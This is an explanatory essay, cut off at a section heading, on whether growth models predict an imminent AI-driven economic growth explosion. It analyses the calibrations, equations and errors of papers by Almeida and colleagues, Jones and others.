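# Is an AI-driven growth explosion imminent, and how far can growth models be trusted on its timing?

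## What a growth explosion is, and how a growth model gives a date

Growth models are small sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its workers, capital (machines and buildings) and state of knowledge. Economists use them to explain why incomes have risen and to project output decades ahead. Several economists have added artificial intelligence to these models to ask whether it could cause a growth explosion, a jump in the growth of world output from roughly 3% a year to 30% or more.

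Growth models give very different answers. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, ran simulations on American data and concluded that no explosion is imminent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that growth accelerates very gradually. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead comes to grow like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces the same result within six years.

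These models all treat knowledge as a product of research, and all let AI contribute to that research. Their forecasts range from "not soon" to "six years" because they differ in a few parameter values and choices of functional form, most of which already appear in the simplest version of the model.

### How fast counts as explosive

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same figure but count a year only if world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, which excludes quick rebounds from disasters. "Imminent" has no agreed definition, so here it means that the explosion starts within about ten years.

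Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of explosion, neither defined by a threshold growth rate such as 30%. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Their simplest route to Type I is an economy in which machines make all the goods. Output then equals A × K, where K is capital and A is how much each unit of capital produces. People save a share s of output and turn it into more machines, so growth equals the growth rate of A plus s × A (ignoring wear and tear). As A improves, growth speeds up for ever, though it can do so slowly. Suppose people save a fifth of output, and A starts at 0.3 and rises by 2% a year. Growth is 8% a year when full automation arrives, and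 takes another 77 years to pass 30%.

A Type II explosion can arise when machines do all the research. Better ideas raise output, higher output allows investment in more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If past ideas also make new ones easier to find, output becomes infinite on a date one can calculate.

One can expect explosive growth without believing in the infinity that the model predicts. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call it physically impossible but expect that growth could rise towards 20–30% a year once machines do all work, because computing power has historically accumulated at about that pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, interprets a singularity as physicists do, as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date. The practical question is how much of the rise in growth the model predicts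 correctly before then.

### The idea production function

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas a machine serves one worker at a time. Once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, for example, everyone can use it. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) builds its theory on this property, which Paul Romer brought into growth economics in 1990. Because everyone can use every idea, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, so explaining growth requires explaining how fast that stock grows.

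The usual answer is the idea production function:

growth rate of ideas = (research effort)^λ × (stock of ideas)^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find new ideas twice as fast. If it is 0.8, doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of new ideas by only 1.74, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures research difficulty. If β is 1, the same team achieves half the growth rate once the stock of ideas has doubled. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

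The growth rate holds steady only if research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of ideas. A country can raise its number of researchers for a while by moving people out of other jobs, but it cannot employ more researchers than it has people. In the long run, research effort therefore grows only as fast as the population, at a rate n, and ideas grow at λn/β. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but population growth, which is set outside the model, determines its long-run rate. If the population stops growing, living standards eventually stop growing too.

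Population once depended on output. For most of history, Davidson argues, more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated over thousands of years. This feedback loop broke around 1880, because families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth in output per person there then settled near 2% a year. AI could restore the loop if people can use output to build more research capacity, as they once used it to raise larger families.

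### Letting machines do part of the research

Jones adds AI by letting capital perform a share a of research tasks. Capital grows along with output, and output grows along with ideas, so each new idea now pays for some of the search for the next one. This offsets part of the research difficulty. With λ set to 1, β shrinks to β − a, and long-run growth becomes

growth = n / (β − a)

If population grows 1% a year and β is 0.66, the model gives growth of 1.5% a year with no automation. Growth rises to 6.3% when machines do half of research tasks (a = 0.5), 16.7% at a = 0.6 and 100% at a = 0.65. It passes 30% when machines do about 63% of the tasks. At 66% the formula breaks down, because the model has a singularity and no steady growth rate exists. On these numbers, machines can take over more than half of research while growth stays well short of explosive, but a few more percentage points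 of automation then make it explosive.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is a β of two thirds, which Jones chose to illustrate the mechanism. The same article reports a value of about 3 for the US economy as a whole, and with that value even complete automation of research raises long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.5%, as long as people still make the goods. The second is that research tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people become "weak links" that limit total output however well the machines perform. Jones also points out that computers, lasers and DNA sequencers have automated parts of research for a century or more, yet American growth has not risen. Growth might have fallen without them, but the record does not directly support the formula.

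Even if every number in it is right, the formula can't give a date, because it takes the automated share of tasks, a, as an assumption. Getting a date requires a further assumption about how fast automation spreads. This could be, for instance, an automation rate x, the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. Starting from a = 0, the automated share reaches 0.66 after 53 years if x is 2%, after 21 years if it is 5%, and after ten years if it is 10%. The growth theory is the same in all three cases, so the difference in dates comes entirely from x.

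### From feedback to a date

The simplest model with a date of its own has one quantity, X, that feeds on itself:

dX/dt = g × X^Φ

X starts at 1 and grows at first at the rate g. The exponent Φ is the strength of the feedback. At Φ = 1 growth stays at g for ever. Above 1, each rise in X raises the growth rate too. A small gain dX takes dX/(gX^Φ) years, and the sum of those times all the way from 1 to infinity is

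T = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years

At a date t along the way, the growth rate is g/(1 − t/T). Starting from growth of 2% a year, that gives:

| Feedback strength (Φ) | Years until X is infinite | Years until growth passes 30% | Size of X by then (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 500 | 467 | 577 billion |
| 1.5 | 100 | 93 | 225 |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 23 | 3.9 |

Whatever the value of Φ, growth passes 30% when fourteen fifteenths of the time to the singularity has elapsed. The date of the singularity is therefore a reasonable estimate of the date of the explosion, even though the singularity will never happen. The last column shows that this estimate is unreliable when feedback is weak. With strong feedback, X has to grow about fourfold before growth is explosive, which is a modest extrapolation, but with weak feedback it has to grow by a factor of 577 billion, and some physical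 limit would surely stop it long before then.

For research, Ord derives Φ from the idea production function. If AI systems do all the research, effort is the available computing power times the efficiency of the software, so better software has the same effect as adding researchers. With computing power fixed, the rate at which software improves is proportional to its current level raised to the power Φ = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β.

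Jones's example has the same form. With all research automated (a = 1) and β at 0.66, Φ is about 1.34. Starting from 2% growth and ignoring population growth, the singularity is then 147 years away, in the 22nd century, or later if capital lags behind output.

Other models give dates only a few years away. For the whole economy, feedback alone would have to be very strong to produce such a date. If growth starts at 3%, Φ must be at least 4 for growth to reach 30% within ten years. Much weaker feedback is enough if growth starts out fast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which X is the quality of AI software. It takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work, which makes Φ only 1.39. But software quality starts out doubling about every 4.5 months, and the singularity comes after 16.7 months.

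They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and their own variations show why. The 16.7-month figure assumes a starting growth rate that would double software in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months with acceleration included, the result is 19.0 months. If software starts by adding 1/4.5 of its level per month, the result is 11.5 months. These three readings of the same "doubling time" therefore give results that differ by more than seven months. When Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, they get a range of dates instead of a single one, and that range stays equally wide relative to the time remaining as the singularity approaches.

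An explosion in software is also different from an explosion in world output. Aghion and colleagues point out that if production requires physical tasks, unbounded machine intelligence may directly add only modestly to output. For output to explode, that intelligence would also have to speed up invention in the physical world.

A further weakness is that the equation raises X to a fixed power, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a model of this kind, in which one condition decides both whether AI progress keeps accelerating and whether it becomes infinite in finite time. Ord shows that growth can accelerate forever without X ever reaching infinity, as happens when X grows at a rate of X × log X. For Ord, the decisive factor is how long it takes to go round the feedback loop once, which means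 training a new system, testing it and putting it to work. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is. Li and colleagues reach the same result for any fixed delay in their models. These findings don't rule out 30% growth, but they mean that the blow-up formula can give too early a date when the loop includes steps that nobody can speed up.

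### Calibration, steady states and transition paths

Calibrating these formulas means choosing their numbers from past data or earlier studies, instead of estimating the whole model at once. Almeida and colleagues, for instance, model general knowledge and AI as two stocks of ideas that help each other grow. They use a β of 3.1 for general knowledge, measured on the whole US economy, and 0.4 for AI, measured on semiconductors. With λ at 0.8 and 1% growth in the number of researchers, general knowledge ends up growing at 1.6% a year and AI at 5.2%. The AI figure depends on a guess that algorithms get harder to improve at the same rate as chips did.

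Those growth rates describe a steady state, the constant rate at which growth in a model eventually settles. The path to it, called the transition path, can take a very long time. Jones calculates how long an economy takes to get halfway back to a steady state of 1% after something has pushed growth up to 2%. It takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2, the value Jones gives for chips. When β is low, meaning that ideas are easy to find, the steady state is a poor guide to growth within a person's lifetime.

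Jones's half-life formula also implies that growth starting at 1.5% would take about 250 years to get halfway to the 16.7% rate that goes with a = 0.6, if capital keeps pace with output. A sudden boost from automation at the start would shorten that time, but the long-run formula doesn't include one.

The United States has been on a transition path for decades. Jones estimates that population growth explains about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual rise in income per person since the 1950s. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a rising share of people in research and better matching of people to jobs, none of which can continue forever.

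Steady-state and transition results can differ enough to change a paper's headline. Almeida and colleagues calculated both for the end of this century, using the same parameters and a shrinking American population. Their steady-state equations put the growth of general knowledge near −0.1% a year, while their transition equations put it at 2.6%. For AI, the figures are −0.5% and 9.0%. Growth over the next ten years depends on the transition path, which much of the literature does not address. For example, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys outcomes from falling growth to a Type II explosion but deliberately covers only long-run effects.

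### Symbols

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Returns to research effort: the percentage rise in new ideas from 1% more effort |
| β | Research difficulty: how strongly the growth of ideas slows as ideas accumulate (β_L for general knowledge, β_A for AI) |
| n | Population growth |
| a | Share of research tasks that machines do |
| x | Automation rate: the share of tasks still done by people that passes to machines each year |
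| σ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily one input or task can replace another |
| Φ | Feedback strength: above 1 growth explodes, below 1 it settles |
| TFP | Total factor productivity: output growth that more capital or labour does not explain, the usual stand-in for ideas |
| AGI | Artificial general intelligence: AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do |

Notation differs between the papers. Jones sometimes writes φ for 1 − β, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for β. Aghion and colleagues use β for the share of tasks that machines do. Ord writes r as Φ, and Li and colleagues write it as λ/β.

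### Possible, likely, near

Much of the disagreement about growth explosions comes from treating three claims as one: that an explosion is possible, that it is likely eventually, and that it is near.

A growth explosion is possible if some attainable set of values pushes the feedback above its threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this condition is easy to meet once AI can replace human labour throughout the economy. Growth then explodes if λ/β plus the exponent on capital in the production of goods exceeds 1. They take λ/β to be 0.32 from American data, so the exponent must be above 0.68. Duplicating every factory and machine would double output, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Someone can accept this result and still doubt that such AI will ever exist.

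Calling an explosion likely means assuming things the equations don't establish, namely that AI gets that far and that regulation, energy supply or scarce materials don't stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu give widespread automation followed by explosive growth about a 50% chance by the end of this century. They also advise against much confidence in that number, because it relies on applying growth models well outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Davidson called explosive growth over the same period "plausible but far from certain".

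How soon a growth explosion could happen depends on how long it takes until AI can do the research, and how long the feedback then needs. The six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation cover only the second period, because the simulation begins with software research already automated. For the first, Growiec and Prettner list published forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task. That is more demanding than automating software research, so these dates are only a rough guide to the wait. Adding six years to each end of the range gives 2033 and 2053. Only the earlier date is imminent, and the 20-year difference comes entirely from the AI forecasts, since the growth model is the same in both cases.

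## The argument from idea production that no explosion is imminent

In January 2024, Almeida and colleagues concluded that no explosion is imminent. They based this on three versions of the idea production function, each with AI helping research in a different way. They took parameter values from earlier studies and population growth from American projections. In the versions they consider reasonable, knowledge growth eventually follows population growth, with or without AI.

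Almeida and colleagues released their paper in a discussion series, where economists circulate provisional work. In February 2026, EconPapers, an online catalogue of economics research, listed no journal version. Its sister catalogue IDEAS lists five later works that cite the paper, and Wim Naudé, one of its three authors, wrote four of them. The paper's algebra contains several slips. Most of them don't affect the conclusion, but the conclusion is sensitive to the parameter values.

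### Why the argument rests on research

Almeida and colleagues accept that AI able to do all human work could bring an explosion, but they set this possibility aside because it requires AGI, which they consider science fiction. Without AGI, they argue, an explosion could come only from automating research, because automating the production of goods will not cause one. The tasks left to people limit how much automating the others can raise output, and if the proceeds go to a few owners, too few customers can afford the extra goods.

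In early 2024 they could write that AI had made no fundamental contribution to theory, and they expected it mainly to assist human researchers. AI's results in mathematics have since made that premise outdated.

If AGI is excluded, the number of researchers depends on the size of the population. In the projections that the paper uses, American population growth falls from 0.5% a year to just below zero by the end of the century. (The paper gives the final rate as −1.0%, but its results fit −0.1%.) The paper also cites Jones's calculation that if the world's population shrank by 1% a year, economic growth would stop within 85 to 250 years. The three models test whether AI can make up for the missing researchers.

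### AI that raises the returns to researchers

In the simplest model, AI helps researchers to rule out dead ends sooner, which raises λ, the returns to research effort:

λ = k × ln(stock of AI knowledge)

Here k measures how much AI helps. Each doubling of AI knowledge adds the same amount to λ, and λ has no upper limit. If the population and AI knowledge both keep growing, the growth rate of ideas rises without limit. If the population shrinks steadily, the loss of researchers eventually outweighs the better tools, and idea growth collapses. If the population stays constant, ideas grow at a fixed multiple of AI's growth rate.

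The published formula for that multiple is wrong. Setting the change in the growth rate to zero in the paper's equation 13 gives

growth of ideas = k × ln(number of researchers) × growth of AI / β_L

Equation 16 mistakenly puts β_L in the numerator and the researcher term in the denominator, because the previous line swaps the subscripts on the two growth rates. As printed, the equation would imply that ideas grow faster the harder they are to find. The corrected formula still gives steady growth with a constant population, so the conclusion stated in the paper's text holds.

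A growth rate that rises without limit can still rise slowly. The paper gives no value for k, but suppose that k is 1, β_L is 3.1, AI knowledge grows by 50% a year and the population by 1%. The growth rate of ideas then rises by about a third of a percentage point each year, and takes nearly 90 years to climb from 2% to 30%. A more serious limitation is that the model takes the growth of AI as given. Almeida and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and give AI its own equation in their second model.

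### AI and general knowledge that speed each other up

The second model has two stocks of ideas, general knowledge and AI knowledge (better algorithms), and each helps researchers to enlarge the other:

growth of general knowledge = (AI knowledge × researchers)^λ_L × (general knowledge)^(−β_L)

growth of AI knowledge = (general knowledge × AI researchers)^λ_A × (AI knowledge)^(−β_A)

In a steady state, the forces that speed up each growth rate must exactly offset those that slow it down. Write g_L for the growth of general knowledge, g_A for that of AI knowledge and n for the growth in the number of researchers, which in the long run is population growth. The two conditions are

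β_L × g_L = λ_L × (g_A + n)

β_A × g_A = λ_A × (g_L + n)

Solving them together gives

g_L = λ_L × (λ_A + β_A) × n / (β_L × β_A − λ_L × λ_A)

g_A = λ_A × (λ_L + β_L) × n / (β_L × β_A − λ_L × λ_A)

The model settles at the growth rates given by the two formulas as long as both βs are positive and β_L × β_A exceeds λ_L × λ_A. If β_L × β_A is smaller, growth keeps accelerating if it starts fast enough, or from any starting rate if the population is growing.

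In the paper's main calibration, a rise in the growth of AI knowledge feeds back on itself, but the effect shrinks with each trip round the loop. The calibration sets β_L = 3.1, β_A = 0.4 and both λs at 0.8. If AI knowledge grows one percentage point faster, general knowledge grows faster by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26 points. That in turn raises the growth of AI knowledge by 0.8/0.4 times as much, or 0.52 points. So 52% of the original increase comes back after one trip and 27% after two. The share that comes back after one trip, the "loop return", is λ_L × λ_A divided by β_L × β_A, here 0.64/1.24. If it were more than 100%, each round would be larger than the last.

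With 1% growth in the number of researchers, the formulas reproduce the paper's long-run rates of 1.6% and 5.2%. This case is the paper's Scenario 1. The other scenarios vary the signs of population growth and of the βs but keep both λs at 0.8. A negative β means ideas get easier to find as they accumulate.

| Scenario | β_L | β_A | n | Outcome in the paper | Outcome from its equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
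| 1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1% | Settles at 1.6% (general) and 5.2% (AI) | The same |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | Settles at −1.6% and −5.2% | Growth fades to zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | Explodes, except from a few exact starting points | Explodes if growth starts above roughly 0.2% (general) and 1.7% (AI); otherwise fades to zero |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1% | Explodes; steady state "the same as in Scenario 1" | Explodes; steady state at −0.7% and −0.1% |
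| 5 | −1 | −2 | −1% | Explodes | Explodes from anything like today's growth rates |

The mistake in Scenario 4 is harmless, since growth moves away from the steady state wherever it lies. The mistake in Scenario 2 matters more, because both growth equations multiply positive numbers and so can never produce a negative rate. If the population shrinks, discovery slows towards a standstill and the stock of knowledge levels off, which is also how Jones describes a future with a vanishing population. The same objection applies to the negative rates that the paper's steady-state equations give for the end of this century. These cases still point to stagnation, but not to a loss of knowledge.

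Almeida and colleagues conclude from the five scenarios that AI can make up for a falling population only by making ideas easier to find, so that at least one β turns negative. They think this is unlikely. However, under their own stability condition, growth also explodes when both βs are positive but their product is too small.

### How close the calibration is to an explosion

The β_A of 0.4 comes from semiconductors, not from AI. In the following test only β_A changes. Everything else stays as in Scenario 1.

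| β_A | β_L × β_A (threshold 0.64) | Loop return | General knowledge, long-run growth | AI knowledge, long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.24 | 52% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 69% | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 83% | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.22 | 0.682 | 94% | 19.4% | 74.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 103% | Explodes | Explodes |

General knowledge grows 30% a year when β_A is about 0.215, and no steady state exists below about 0.206. Lowering β_A from 0.4 to 0.3 adds less than two percentage points to this growth rate, whereas lowering it from 0.25 to 0.22 adds thirteen. If the true value is between 0.2 and 0.4, the model allows anything from slightly slower growth than today's to an explosion.

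Both ends of that range are estimates for the computer chip industry. Jones's β of 0.2 is based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, while the 0.4 is based on the industry's measured productivity. Switching from one to the other moves the model between the first and last rows of the table.

The λ of 0.8 creates a separate problem. The studies behind the β values of 3.1 and 0.4 compared the growth of research effort with the growth of ideas, which gives only the ratio of β to λ. The researchers set λ to 1 to get a value for β. Almeida and colleagues kept those βs but lowered λ to 0.8, which weakens the feedback without a matching change in difficulty. Setting λ back to 1 raises the loop return from 52% (0.64/1.24) to 81% (1/1.24), and long-run growth to 5.8% for general knowledge and 17.1% for AI.

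Keeping λ at 0.8 and adjusting the βs to match gives the same result. The βs become 2.48 and 0.32, their product is 0.79, and 0.64 is again 81% of it. Used consistently, the paper's own sources still imply a steady state, but with growth more than three times as fast as the published figure. The same consistent treatment with the Moore's law value implies an explosion, because 3.1 × 0.2 is 0.62, which is below the threshold of 1.

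The paper also checks its results against a second set of values, with β_L at 0.2, β_A at 0.14 and both λs at 0.1. It draws on *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), which pools earlier estimates of how much past ideas help new research. For the duplication of research, it cites a companion study, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018). Other values come from *The determinants of AI innovation across European firms* (Igna and Venturini, 2023). The paper's abstract describes the simulations as calibrated on American data, but Igna and Venturini used the patents of European companies from 1995 to 2016.

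With these values the product of the βs is 0.028, and it would have to fall to 0.01 for the model to explode. Only 36% of an initial boost therefore feeds back through the loop. Population growth of 1% gives long-run growth of 1.3% for general knowledge and 1.7% for AI. With the projected American population, both growth rates start below 1% and end slightly below zero. For the model to explode through a change in β_A alone, β_A would have to fall by almost two thirds, from 0.14 to 0.05, compared with about half in the main calibration.

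This second calibration is therefore safer than the main one if β_A is in doubt, but not if λ is. Its λ of 0.1 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only 7%, and with a λ of 0.17 the model would predict an explosion. The two calibrations agree on the outcome but describe research in opposite ways. In the main one, extra researchers help a lot and ideas quickly get harder to find, while in the second, extra researchers hardly help and ideas get harder to find only slowly. Combining λ from the first with the βs from the second would give a violent explosion, so the agreement between the calibrations is weaker support than two independent tests would be.

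### What happens if AI works on AI

In the equation for AI knowledge, people do all the research, with help from general knowledge but not from AI. A better algorithm speeds up research in chemistry or engineering, but its only direct effect on the search for the next algorithm is to make that search harder, through β_A.

To add the missing link, suppose that 1% more AI knowledge directly speeds up AI research by m%. This offsets part of the difficulty, so β_A effectively becomes 0.4 − m, and the model explodes once m passes 0.19. Almeida and colleagues assume that 1% more AI knowledge speeds up general research by 0.8%. An effect on AI research only a quarter as large would be enough to make the model explode.

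If AI helped AI researchers as much as it helped other researchers, the effective β_A in the paper's main calibration would be −0.4. This is the value in Scenario 3, which the paper presents as an unusual case in which algorithms get easier to find. The main calibration reaches it without that assumption. Davidson and colleagues put this feedback from AI to AI research at the centre of their 2026 model.

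Such an explosion need not come soon. With an effective β_A of −0.4, population growth of 1%, and starting growth of 1.6% for general knowledge and 5.2% for AI, general knowledge would take about thirty years to reach growth of 30% a year. Over the first twenty years, its growth rate would rise only from 1.6% to 2.6%.

Excluding AGI has an equally direct effect, because the conclusion that growth follows demography holds only as long as researchers are human. Long-run growth in this model is proportional to n, the growth rate of the number of researchers. General knowledge grows at 1.6 times n, so if the research workforce grew by 19% a year, general knowledge would grow by 30% a year, with every β and λ unchanged and the loop still stable. No human population could grow that fast, but a population of AI researchers running on an expanding stock of computers might.

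Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their two-stock model also leaves out physical capital. The model has no output or investment, so it lacks the loop in Jones's formula through which output pays for research. It also leaves out households, which could speed growth or slow it. A large fall in demand for the goods that AI makes cheap could hold growth back. Automation could also change the birth rate. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which automation can raise or lower the number of children people want, depending on how it changes the relative prices of what people and machines produce.

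The simulations have no goods sector, so they produce growth rates for ideas but not for GDP, although the paper defines an explosion by the growth of world output. As a rough conversion, if general knowledge raises each worker's output one for one, Scenario 1 implies GDP growth of 2.6% a year, with 1.6% from ideas and 1% from population. AI knowledge counts in that sum only through what it adds to general knowledge. This favours the paper's conclusion, because even very fast progress in AI does not yet count as an economic explosion.

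### AI that makes past knowledge easier to use

The third model treats AI as a way of finding, summarising and combining what people already know. It makes β_L depend on how much AI knowledge there is relative to general knowledge:

β_L = 1 − ln(c + AI knowledge / general knowledge)

where c is a constant, which the authors set to zero in part of their analysis. They take a starting ratio of 0.81 to 32.1 from Igna and Venturini, so with c at zero β_L begins at 4.7 and new ideas are very hard to find. As AI catches up, β_L falls. It reaches zero when the stock of AI knowledge is 2.7 times the stock of general knowledge, and beyond that point past ideas would make new ones easier to find.

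Even so, growth does not explode in the model. If general knowledge grows faster than AI, AI becomes scarce relative to it, β_L rises again and discovery slows. AI cannot grow faster than general knowledge for long either, because in this version general knowledge does not help improve it. People improve AI at a long-run rate of λ_A × n/β_A, which is 0.7% a year with the second set of parameter values and population growth of 1%. The ratio of the two stocks settles where general ideas are as hard to find as AI ideas, and both stocks then grow at 0.7% a year.

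The paper's figures for this model do not fit its equations. Its graph of steady-state growth starts near 15% a year and falls to about −3%, roughly thirty times population growth throughout. With the stated stocks, the printed steady-state formula gives less than 0.1%. That formula is doubtful, because it subtracts one stock from the other where the model uses the logarithm of their ratio. But the corrected version also stays below 1%. The error in the graph makes growth look faster than the model allows, and correcting it strengthens the case against an explosion.

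The strength of that case depends on the structure of the model, which rules out an AI-driven explosion by assuming that AI advances only as fast as human researchers can push it. Someone who expects AI to take over that work will reject the assumption, and no estimate of c or λ would settle the disagreement.

### From the long run to the next ten years

"Not imminent" is a claim about the near future, but most of the figures behind it describe steady states, which the two-stock model takes a very long time to approach. After the initial adjustment, the gap between actual and long-run growth closes at a rate of λ × n. With λ at 0.8 and population growth (n) of 1%, half of the gap remains after 87 years, and in the second calibration this takes almost 700 years.

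On the main calibration's transition path, AI knowledge grows for around ten years at a rate that Almeida and colleagues call explosive, then slows sharply. General knowledge has a much weaker burst of growth. In the second calibration, the burst is smaller but lasts longer. Almeida and colleagues infer that explosive growth due to AI may occur "only in the very short-run". But if "imminent" means within ten years, the question is about the very short run.

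These bursts also cannot be used to predict when growth will surge or how high it will go. The growth equations need the levels of the starting stocks of general and AI knowledge, but the paper specifies only their ratio, 32.1 to 0.81. Multiplying both stocks by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, but it raises AI's initial growth rate by a factor of 2.5 and lowers that of general knowledge by a factor of 200. The size of the burst therefore depends on the units chosen for counting ideas.

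Starting from growth rates instead of stocks avoids this problem, so the next table begins with general knowledge growing at 1.6% a year and the population at 1%. AI knowledge initially grows either at 5.2%, its long-run rate in Scenario 1, or much faster. The rates are continuously compounded, so growth of 100% multiplies AI knowledge by 2.7 in a year.

| Parameters | AI growth at the start | Growth of general knowledge |
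|---|---|---|
| β_A = 0.4, λ = 0.8 (main calibration) | 5.2% | Stays at 1.6% |
| β_A = 0.4, λ = 0.8 | 50% | Peaks at 5.6% after about 12 years |
| β_A = 0.4, λ = 0.8 | 100% | Peaks just under 9% after about 8 years |
| β_A = 0.2, λ = 1 (Moore's law) | 5.2% | Passes 30% after about a century |
| β_A = 0.2, λ = 1 | 100% | Passes 30% after 8 to 9 years |

The main calibration passes this test better than one might expect. Even if AI knowledge starts by almost tripling every year, growth in general knowledge stays well below 30% a year. It could reach 30% only if AI knowledge were growing by more than 115% a year at that moment, because slower AI growth would not help enough to outweigh the difficulty of finding general ideas when they are already growing so fast. Growth of 9% would still transform the economy, and the long-run figure of 1.6% does not show this.

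With the Moore's law value, the model produces an explosion in both cases, but the wait ranges from under a decade to a century. β_A and λ determine whether an explosion eventually happens, but its date depends at least as much on AI's initial rate of improvement, which the paper does not calibrate. The paper's conclusion that an explosion is not imminent could therefore be right even if its parameter values are wrong, and an explosion could come early in a model whose long-run growth rates look modest.

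The wording of the main result leaves the same gap. Almeida and colleagues find that AI alone "may not be sufficient" to accelerate the growth of ideas indefinitely. Growth could still rise to 30% a year, stay there for fifteen years, multiplying world output about fiftyfold, and then decline without contradicting that finding.

### The case for expecting less from AI

Several of the paper's reasons for caution do not depend on the calibration. The main one is that AI may add to the duplication and waste in research. The paper cites a study of bioscience laboratories in which automation left researchers with more routine work, such as checking data and supervising robots. Ownership of AI patents is heavily concentrated, so the gains may spread slowly. Careless use of AI can also produce results that nobody can reproduce, for instance when a system's training data also appear in its tests.

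In the model, all of this would lower λ and so make an explosion less likely. With the βs of the main calibration, lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.6 would cut the loop return from 52% to 29%. However, none of the evidence the paper cites measures the effect on λ, and the paper also reports an experiment in which teams using a language model produced more ideas, and more creative ones, than teams without one.

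The paper also acknowledges how little is known about research difficulty. It discusses work by Leonardo Klüppel and Anne Marie Knott, who found no sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Their result corresponds to a β_L slightly below zero instead of 3.1. They blame the decline in research productivity on poor organisation and duplicated effort. Neither calibration uses their estimates, so the paper never tests the case that would most undermine its conclusion.

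The paper ends with modest and fair caveats: other combinations of AI and general knowledge are possible, a full growth model with capital and households would give more precise numbers, and someone should estimate the new equations from data. Its abstract calls the conditions for an explosion "very specific and perhaps unlikely", and the "perhaps" suits the evidence better than the flat statement that follows it.

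Naudé has since repeated the conclusion with fewer qualifications. An undated article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, calls an explosion "unlikely" and still treats the idea that people can manufacture labour as science fiction. It adds heavy regulation to the things that could slow AI's contribution to research. Its numerical argument relies on the β of 3.1, which in Jones's formula makes an explosion impossible even when machines do all the research. That formula has a single stock of ideas, so it leaves out the faster-improving AI sector that Almeida and colleagues introduced, and with it the feedback that can bring their model close to an explosion.

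This view reflects a wider pessimism about technology. Naudé (2024), in *What They Don’t Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School*, argues that rich countries have been stagnating since the 1970s and that AI will not rescue them, because it needs too much energy and water to keep expanding. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, adds a physical limit. If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, waste heat alone would boil the surface of the Earth in 400 years. At 30% a year, this would take about 35 years. This is a good reason to reject infinite output, but it leaves room for a decade or two of explosive growth first. An energy shortage in the next few years would matter more for the timing, but it would do so by slowing the growth of computing power, which none of the three models includes.

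Naudé argues that an explosion through full replacement of human labour "can be discounted" until someone invents AGI. An explosion through research is "highly conditional", because it requires that ideas stop getting harder to find and that researchers stay as productive as they are. Naudé takes the first condition from the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which automating research leaves long-run growth unchanged if ideas get harder to find.

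Naudé misreads one assumption of that model. Naudé writes that AI and people can easily replace each other in it, with σ above 1, but by the formula for σ in the same paper, the assumption implies a σ below 1. The result that automation changes nothing in the long run therefore holds when research tasks are poor substitutes for one another. It does not show that AI would fail to raise growth if they were good substitutes.

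## The argument that tasks left to people will keep growth slow

In the model by Almeida and colleagues, growth doesn't explode because AI only assists researchers. Jones and Tonetti give AI a much larger role, with machines taking over task after task in research, factories and offices, and each advance helping to bring about the next. Growth still picks up slowly in their main simulation, because the tasks still left to people limit the gains from automating the others.

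The paper is a working draft, and its results changed considerably during 2026. January's simulation ended in a growth explosion, March's main simulation levelled off at a high but steady growth rate, and the simulations Jones presented in May show faster growth than March's. In all three versions, growth starts slowly if AI continues the past pattern of automation.

### How weak links limit output

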